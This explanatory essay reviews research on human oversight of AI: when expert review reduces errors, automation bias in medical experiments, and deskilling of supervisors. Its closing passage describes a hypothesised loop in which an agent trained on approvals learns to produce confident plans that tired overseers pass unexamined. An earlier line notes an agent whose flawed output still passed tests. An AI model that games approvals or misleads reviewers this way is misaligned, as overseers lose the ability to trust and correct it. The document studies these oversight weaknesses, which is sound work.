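*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which experts knew the work but not the system. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses, which would have shown them where to look.

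Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found the opposite gap among 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from one company. They used agents regularly, but sometimes for work they did not know well. One released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking that the lines "looked legit". The feature worked, and a professional programmer can judge unfamiliar code better than an outsider can, but code that looks right to a newcomer can still contain a mistake that a Go specialist would recognise. Another developer usually had to trust the model when working with an unfamiliar code library.

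Several of the developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This is reasonable if the tests are good, but the agent that used a single fly also produced numbers that passed. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Such agreement is weaker evidence the more the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

A supervisor with neither kind of knowledge can still follow instructions from someone who has it. For example, following the instruction "Check that the file contains one row for each fly" would have caught the fly error and only requires counting rows. Passi and Singh similarly recommend automated alerts and simple summaries for novices, and detailed records for experts on high-stakes tasks. But a checklist or an alert covers only the failures that its writer thought of.

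### When does review reduce errors?

A supervisor who catches some errors can still make the results worse, as the condition for synergy showed. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat supervision as signal detection, the task of telling a signal from noise. A corrected error is a hit, and a needless correction is a false alarm.

As before, *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and *f* is the share of right ones that the supervisor spoils. With *h* for the share of wrong ones corrected (the earlier *c*), the share of errors left after review is

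*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first term is the errors that the supervisor missed, and the second is the errors that the supervisor introduced. The total is smaller than *e* only if the synergy condition holds, which can be rearranged as

*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

The supervisor must be more likely to change a wrong output than a right one, by a factor greater than the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, that factor must be more than 19. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the factor must be more than 99.

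In an invented example of 1,000 decisions, an expert supervisor corrects 80% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 1% of the right ones, so the first rate is 80 times the second. A non-expert corrects 20% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones, so the first rate is 4 times the second.

| Supervisor and machine | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
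|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, machine wrong 5% of the time | 50 | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| Non-expert, machine wrong 5% of the time | 50 | 40 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| Expert, machine wrong 1% of the time | 10 | 2 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| Non-expert, machine wrong 1% of the time | 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 57.5 |

With the less accurate machine, the expert removes more than half of the errors, while the non-expert adds 37.5 errors. With the more accurate machine, even the expert adds slightly more errors than they remove, because 990 decisions are already right and only 10 are wrong. A supervisor who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones changes both at the same rate, so the ratio is 1 and review helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time.

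These figures assume that the expert's behaviour does not change as the machine improves, which may be unrealistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the expert might catch fewer than 80%. But an expert who knows that the machine is right 99% of the time should demand stronger evidence before overruling it.

Signal detection theory can estimate how much this second adjustment helps. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses a basic version of the theory, which separates how well people distinguish two kinds of case from how much evidence they require before they respond. This version implies that the invented expert does best with the more accurate machine by correcting only about 55% of its errors while spoiling about 0.12% of its right decisions. That leaves about 5.7 errors instead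 of 11.9, which makes the expert useful.

The invented non-expert has no comparable remedy. Under the same model, this person does best by leaving practically every decision alone, even with the less accurate machine. Urging them to be more vigilant would probably make results worse, because someone who intervenes more readily catches more errors but also overturns more correct decisions. Domain expertise helps a supervisor tell errors from correct decisions. System knowledge, here knowing how often the machine is wrong, helps them decide how readily to act on a suspicion.

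### What if some errors cost more?

The arithmetic so far assumes that all errors are equally harmful, that the supervisor correctly fixes every error they catch, and that review uses no resources.

A missed error is often worse than a needless correction. A bank, for example, would usually rather delay an honest payment than send money to a thief. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a spoiled decision, review reduces the total harm when *h*/*f* exceeds (1 − *e*)/(*k* × *e*). With a machine that is wrong 1% of the time, review by the expert from the table is worthwhile once *k* exceeds about 1.24, even if the expert becomes no more cautious. Review by the non-expert is worthwhile only when *k* exceeds 24.75 with that machine, or 4.75 with the less accurate one.

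If a missed error costs ten times as much as a spoiled decision, the non-expert supervising the less accurate machine reduces the total cost of errors from 500 units to 447.5, even though the number of errors rises from 50 to 87.5. A company that counted only errors would conclude that this supervisor was harmful, although the bank's customers might be better off.

The assumption about repairs favors the non-expert, who may notice that an output is wrong without knowing what the right one is. The non-expert would do better to pass suspicious cases to the expert. With the less accurate machine, that would be 57.5 cases out of 1,000, of which 10 are errors. If the expert performs as well on these cases as on the rest, the expert repairs 8 errors and introduces about 0.5, leaving 42.5. This is far fewer than the 87.5 that remain when the non-expert makes the changes, and it takes little of the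 expert's time. It is still much worse than the 19.5 that remain when the expert reviews everything, because the non-expert does not notice the other 40 errors.

Review also takes time. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), review is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. With the less accurate machine, the expert lowers the error rate from 5% to 1.95%, or 3.05 percentage points. Reviewing every decision is therefore worthwhile if an error costs more than about 33 times as much as a review.

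*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a similar case, in which looking up a figure in a draft takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking a whole draft takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. This threshold assumes that the check always finds the error. If the checker found only one error in five, the threshold would rise to 22.5%, even if they never made a correct figure wrong.

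## How much does expertise help in experiments?

People who know the work should be better at catching a machine's mistakes than people who do not. Researchers have tested this mostly in medicine, where they can give students, trainees and specialists the same task and compare their answers with an established diagnosis. In a typical experiment, participants judge a set of images with advice from an AI, and the researchers count how often each group follows the advice when it is wrong.

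A supervisor in such an experiment can err by accepting a false alarm, overlooking something the AI missed, or rejecting correct advice. Expertise does not seem to help equally with all three errors.

### Wrong advice about scans and X-rays

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was real. For each mammogram, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard description of breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

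| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which also reports that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice. When given wrong advice, these radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still gave the wrong category more than half the time.

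All three groups departed from about a fifth of correct suggestions, with almost no difference by experience, which limits how much even the veterans could improve on the machine's accuracy. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the 40 test images, the rates in the table imply that beginners would get about 62% of images right and veterans about 71%, compared with 70% for someone who accepted every suggestion. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the veterans behaved the same way, they would get about 80% right, compared with 95% for the machine.

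The experiment did not measure how well the radiologists would have done without advice. The 80% in the middle column is their accuracy with correct advice. If that advice helped them, the fall to 20% or 45% overstates the harm from wrong advice. The images with wrong suggestions may also have been hard to categorise.

A smaller experiment with real software did include that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from the commercial program mdbrain and once without. On half of the scans, the program had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

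The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the spots the program falsely marked in 19 of 30 ratings without the program, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three board-certified neuroradiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the program. The three readers with intermediate experience went from 18 to 14, a drop small enough to be chance. The false alarms also led the least experienced readers to recommend a follow-up MRI scan in 21 cases instead of 9, while the neuroradiologists recommended slightly fewer with the program than without it.

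This is the clearest evidence that expertise can protect people from a machine's mistakes, although it comes from only three specialists. But the beginners also gained the most from the program. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the neuroradiologists found 94% without it. Whether the program helped the beginners overall depends on how one weighs a missed aneurysm, which can burst and kill, against an unnecessary scan.

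Outside the experiment, false alarms would far outnumber real findings. Kim and colleagues cite figures for programs of this kind and an aneurysm rate of about 2% of people. Together, these imply that only about one flagged scan in ten would contain an aneurysm. A hospital that relied on beginners to check the program could therefore order many unnecessary scans.

Knowledge may not be enough to prevent these scans, because an expert may recognise a false alarm and still order one. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up on a mark they doubted because of the legal risk of ignoring it.

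*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 radiography students with 40 qualified radiographers. Participants looked at X-rays of arms and hands and decided whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by the AI's verdict and confidence level. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

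When the verdict was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, the students gained 13.0 points and the radiographers 14.7. The students said the verdict had changed their minds in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers. Yet the radiographers benefited at least as much from correct verdicts, which is what one would want from a supervisor.

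The two groups differed significantly in how often they changed their minds, but not in accuracy, where the differences could easily be due to chance. Each person saw only three examinations, so the radiographers' result under wrong advice is based on 39 final decisions. Over 40% of participants used a mobile phone, which makes hairline fractures hard to see and may have hidden some of the radiographers' advantage.

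### When the AI misses something

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many of the readers in their study said they were not very worried about such misses, because they assumed the maker had tuned the software to find nearly everything.

The evidence suggests that expertise does not fully protect supervisors from an automated system's errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten professional breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The typical reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when working without the AI, but only 39% when working with it. The study was small and contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

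A plausible reason for the difference is that a false alarm shows the expert where to look. A neuroradiologist who sees a mark on a harmless vessel loop can inspect that spot and recognise the loop. When the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to inspect, so the reader must search the whole image as carefully as if there were no AI. Expertise helps people recognise what they see, but it may help them less to keep searching carefully. The students in Skitka's flying experiment had a similar problem with events that their computer aid failed to report, even though reading the gauges took no expertise.

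### An AI that gets worse

Supervisors are also supposed to notice when a system that used to work has started to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 participants who classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

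The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since the AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, they accepted its wrong answer 42% of the time. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three they did better than the AI alone but worse than people without it. Schlicker and colleagues relate both shortfalls to a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of when combinations of humans and AI are useful.

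Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although by then every answer it gave was wrong.

Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their classification. This did not help overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to because someone who has already formed an opinion can compare it with the AI's. In the last block, the people who judged first were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does not support the idea that it helps.

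The participants' first judgments stayed about equally accurate throughout, so their ability to hear heart murmurs had not declined. But their confidence in those judgments fell as the AI deteriorated. When they disagreed with the AI, many seem to have doubted their own hearing and switched to its answer. They had some reason to do so, because they had been told that the AI was 96% accurate. That figure was no longer true once the AI deteriorated.

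Neither experience nor the participants' ratings of their own skill with a stethoscope affected the results. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that expertise protects supervisors, but the sample was not ideal for testing it. Of the 48 participants, 37.5% were final-year medical students and another 40% were junior doctors in training. Only 11 were experienced physicians, and they came from various specialties. An anaesthetist with 20 years of practice may not have much more recent experience of classifying recorded murmurs than a student who has just studied them. The experiment shows that general medical training is not enough to protect supervisors, but it leaves open how a group of experienced cardiologists would do.

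Only in the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. They therefore cannot tell how much of the final drop in accuracy came from the AI's wrong answers and how much from the mismatched pictures. A real AI's accuracy would also rarely fall from 90% to 0% within 40 patients, and a slower decline would presumably be harder to notice.

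### Rejecting good advice

Experts might also do harm by trusting themselves too much. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 endoscopists, 4 of whom they classed as experts. The endoscopists looked for early tumours, with and without an AI system, in 96 videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer.

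In the decisions that Roser and colleagues analysed, endoscopists were right 69% of the time before they saw the AI's advice and 74% of the time afterwards. The AI was right about 85% of the time, so the endoscopists would have done better by accepting all its suggestions. In 16% of the decisions, the AI was right but the endoscopist's final answer was wrong. When the researchers asked why, some endoscopists could say only that the AI's suggestion "did not feel right".

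Roser and colleagues conclude that experts were particularly reluctant to trust the AI. They found that experts were more likely than others to switch from a right answer to a wrong one although the AI's suggestion was correct. But this finding rests on five decisions by experts and six by non-experts. The rest of their data shows little difference between the groups:

| | Experts | Non-experts |
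|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the AI's advice | 71% of 282 | 68% of 752 |
| Wrong in the end although the AI was right | 19% of 240 | 19% of 640 |
| Switched from right to wrong when the AI was wrong | 5 of 18 | 15 of 52 |

The experts rejected good advice and were misled by bad advice about as often as the non-experts. This is probably because the experts were hardly better at the task to begin with (first row), which would limit their advantage in judging the AI's answers. The experts averaged 15 years of practice and the non-experts 10, and the non-experts already assessed about 60 Barrett's cases a year.

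Nearly all the rejections of the AI's good advice came from endoscopists who were wrong at first and did not change their minds. Someone who cannot see a tumour in the video has no independent reason to believe an AI that reports one, so stubbornness is not the only possible explanation. An AI that is better than its supervisor will often be right for reasons the supervisor cannot check.

Something similar may happen with language models. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers proposed that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions because they contradicted a first impression, but others may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either explanation.

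### Does it help to know about AI?

A supervisor who lacks domain expertise may still know a lot about AI, and employers may find it easier to teach staff about AI than about medicine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, that tested whether knowledge of AI affects how people use advice. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong half the time.

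People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The curve is suggestive, but it includes all changes of answer, even those from wrong to right, so a person who switches less often is not necessarily a better supervisor. There were also few people at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

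The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice rounds with no time limit, which is hardly better than guessing. Most of them were like supervisors who do not understand the work. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. This difference was about as large as the one associated with knowledge of AI.

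Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group in 9.0%. The rates are about 8% and 18% when counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong and adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

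Cadets knew more about AI than the public and got 77% of practice answers correct, compared with 52%. But once Kahn and colleagues accounted for who was a cadet, neither AI background nor practice score predicted whether a person would follow wrong advice. Military training may instead have made the cadets more careful, or the academy may select careful people. The comparison is also uneven because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common.

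The cadets did pay more attention than the public to how reliable an adviser was supposed to be, which is a simple form of system knowledge. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6% of the time when it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. This comparison is hard to interpret because the number of rounds counted is about the same as the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include many rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, and keeping that answer does not amount to rejecting the advice.

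*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to look at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

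Physicians who received only unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors, so the loss on those three was probably about twice as large.

These physicians had both medical knowledge and general training in AI, and wrong advice still misled them. But the trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The training covered language models in general, so it could not have taught the physicians which three cases contained errors. To find the errors, they had to know the medicine and check each suggestion against the case.

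People may follow bad advice from an AI partly for reasons that have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. If people follow bad advice because they are unsure of their own answers, becoming surer of those answers will help more than a course on how AI works.

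### Why do the studies disagree?

Much of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from how they define an expert. Kim and colleagues' neuroradiologists specialised in the kind of scan they were reading. Without the AI, they found far more aneurysms than the beginners did, and they were not misled by any of the false alarms. Roser and colleagues' experts were only slightly better than the others without AI, and they did no better with it. In the heart-sound experiment, "experience" meant years of work in any branch of medicine. These results suggest that a supervisor's accuracy on the specific task matters more than seniority. It would be useful to have candidates do a sample of the work without the machine before appointing a supervisor.

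The groups were also too small to settle the question. The most experienced groups had five members in the mammography experiment, three in the aneurysm experiment, four in the Barrett's experiment and eleven in the heart-sound experiment. In groups this small, a finding that experience made "no difference" may mean only that the experiment could not detect one. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* studied 42 physicians and found no significant difference in how much mid-career and senior doctors gained from AI, but it warns against concluding from so small a sample that they gained equally.

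The percentages are not directly comparable either. The heart-sound task had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong suggestion was automatically right. A radiologist who rejected a wrong BI-RADS category still had to choose the right one from several others. This may explain part of the gap between 58% correct in the heart-sound experiment and 20% to 45% in the BI-RADS experiment.

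Finally, the experiments used very different AI systems, and several of them were not AI systems at all.

| Task | Source of the advice | How much of it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Simulated | 12 of 40 images, after 10 correct ones |
| Brain aneurysms | Commercial software, mdbrain version 4 | At least one false alarm on 10 of 20 scans |
| Arm and hand X-rays | Research model, tested with users in 2021 | 9 of 21 examinations |
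| Heart sounds | Answers edited by hand | 10%, 40%, 50%, then 100% |
| Barrett's esophagus | Working AI system, Verit-AI | About 15% of decisions |
| Aircraft, both surveys | Simulated | Half, at random |
| Written cases, AI-trained physicians | GPT-4o with planted errors | 3 of 6 cases |

The research model for X-rays was poor even for its time, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o with much stronger models. This matters most for the trial in which GPT-4 did not improve physicians' scores, because a newer model might be easier to use well. It matters less for the experiments with planted errors, which measured how people respond to wrong advice, whatever its source. Newer models would give wrong advice less often, but the experiments cannot show whether people would find the remaining errors easier or harder to spot.

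Most of these experiments exaggerate the total harm because they showed participants many more AI errors than a deployed system should make. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, with no loss of specificity. An AI that is usually right can bring a large overall benefit despite automation bias. But frequent errors also give participants more chances to become suspicious, so the same radiologists might catch a smaller share of the AI's mistakes in a clinic than in the laboratory.

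On this evidence, expertise in the specific task partly protects against false alarms, especially when the machine points to something the expert can inspect. The evidence that it protects against omissions is much weaker, and the heart-sound experiment suggests that general medical experience does not help people notice when a system is getting worse. General knowledge of AI has not been shown to replace either kind of protection.

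The medical experiments probably understate the value of knowing the work, because even their novices had some relevant training. The "inexperienced" readers of brain scans were doctors training in radiology, and the radiography students were already studying X-rays. None of the medical experiments included anyone as new to the work as a hiring program's supervisor who has never recruited anyone. The closest equivalents are the members of the public in the aircraft surveys, who did barely better than chance before they received any advice, so most of them would have struggled to tell an AI's wrong answer from a right one.

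## Why do supervisors lose the skills they need?

The specialists who recognised false alarms on brain scans had years of practice at reading such scans. In most jobs, people acquire domain expertise by doing the work. Once a machine does the work, its supervisors practise less, and new staff may never practise at all. Deskilling includes both losing a skill and never acquiring it.

### Bainbridge's argument

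Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the loss of these skills matters in places such as chemical plants and power stations. Engineers automate routine control, and the operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong.

Operators lose fine control skills when they don't use them. An experienced operator can raise a temperature smoothly to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched the plant for years may overcorrect like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often.

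The operator usually takes over when the plant is already behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than normal running does. Automation makes this harder because it does the easier, routine work that would otherwise keep the operator in practice. If the temperature then starts to swing, an operator who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was too large.

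Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators. An operator whose controller fails every week gets about fifty chances a year to practise, while one whose controller fails every five years gets almost none and has to practise some other way.

Bainbridge argues that operators' skills fade, but she did not follow operators to measure how fast. Her argument applies less to plants that can stop cheaply and safely, because she recommends that they shut themselves down, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

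### Losing a skill and never learning it

Many of the supervisors Bainbridge wrote about had once run their plants by hand. She warned that automated systems depended on the skills these supervisors had learned that way, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

An expert who is out of practice may need only a refresher, and may at least remember that a certain check exists, but a newcomer never learned the skills. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching alone could provide them, because people who learn the theory of a plant without practical exercises probably won't understand or remember much of it. Automating junior work can therefore remove the training for senior work, even if nobody thought of the junior work as training.

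The change from one generation to the next can be slow. Suppose a department automates its work and then replaces a random tenth of its staff each year. About 48% of the staff would have experience doing the work by hand after seven years, and about 12% after 20 years.

### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known recent evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that turned the software on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how well the doctors did without it.

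The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In roughly the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate was still lower after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

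This matters for supervision because doctors must be able to find polyps on their own to catch the ones the software misses. The harm to patients is less clear. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six earlier. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could also explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The true increase was probably larger, because the count leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software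 arrived.

Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. A doctor who is used to the software marking polyps might search less carefully without it, even if they still can search well. They could miss polyps either way, but a habit is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

The Hospitalist reports that detection rates fell in several centres and among most of the doctors, and that the researchers were surprised to see larger falls in centres that had started with higher rates. This could mean that skill gives little protection, but a rate that was high partly by luck would also tend to fall further in the next period, with or without AI.

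The closest thing to a replication found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
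|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after AI as before it, but they had gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly either, but the AI had not helped them, so they may never have relied on it. Their result is also compatible with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

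Both studies may be right. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, although the doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time. In a wider review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

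Learning with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures. With only six people, though, the difference could come from the individuals rather than their training.

### Accountants without their software

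An accounting firm in Northern Europe lost a skill more completely. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the firm the pseudonym AccComp. Its accountants tracked depreciation, the loss in value of clients' buildings, machines and vehicles over time. This work is complicated because a company's accounts and its tax return can show different depreciation for the same year, and someone has to track the difference.

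In 2008, AccComp bought a program that calculated depreciation and filled in a report that looked like the official tax form. It worked very well, and questions from the tax office became rare. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants seldom looked at the explanations, and they began to submit its reports without checking them. When the tax office did ask something, one accountant pasted in the answer the program suggested.

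In 2015, managers dropped the program to simplify the firm's computer systems. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, because the old program had recorded them automatically. One accountant recalled that they "didn't even know" that this needed doing. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's maker to correct the reports.

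The accountants recovered the skill by studying old client files, working out the program's logic from its spreadsheets, and attending the firm's newly compulsory training. By mid-2017 they were clearly improving.

This is strong evidence that people can lose track of work for which they are still responsible. But it comes from one firm, and only four of the 16 people interviewed had experienced the loss first-hand. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied the firm after the program had gone, so they relied on people's memories and could not test anyone's skill before and after. Two of the accountants had joined the department at about the time the program arrived and had never learned the subject as deeply as a colleague with long experience, so the case includes skills that never fully developed as well as skills that faded.

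### Learning to code with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested more directly whether people fail to learn when they have help. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

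According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which a supervisor of AI-written code has to do. The programmers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them themselves, which probably helped them learn. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

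How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
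| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. But the groups were very small, and Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone a way of using the AI, so the people who asked about concepts may have been quicker learners anyway.

The random assignment makes this study better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study or the accounting case. However, it covers about half an hour of work and a quiz immediately afterwards, so it cannot show what people would know after months on the job. The participants were programmers new to Trio, and more than half had coded for at least seven years. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which need fewer questions from the user, but they did not test this.

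An earlier experiment with complete beginners, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), had a different result. Learners who had used an AI code generator did about as well as those who hadn't on later tests without it, including one after a week. They also had to modify code by hand during the training, which may have given them the practice that people miss when they paste in a finished answer.

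### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent gathers the evidence, compares the options and does the work, the person who approves it gets less practice at these tasks and gradually becomes worse at judging whether the agent did them well. Lapses of attention while the agent is running add to the problem.

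Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could affect the agents themselves, though they do not show that it has happened. Suppose a company treats each approval as a sign that its agent did a good job, and trains the agent to get more approvals. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it is short and confidently worded, training then favours similar plans, which supervisors examine even less closely.

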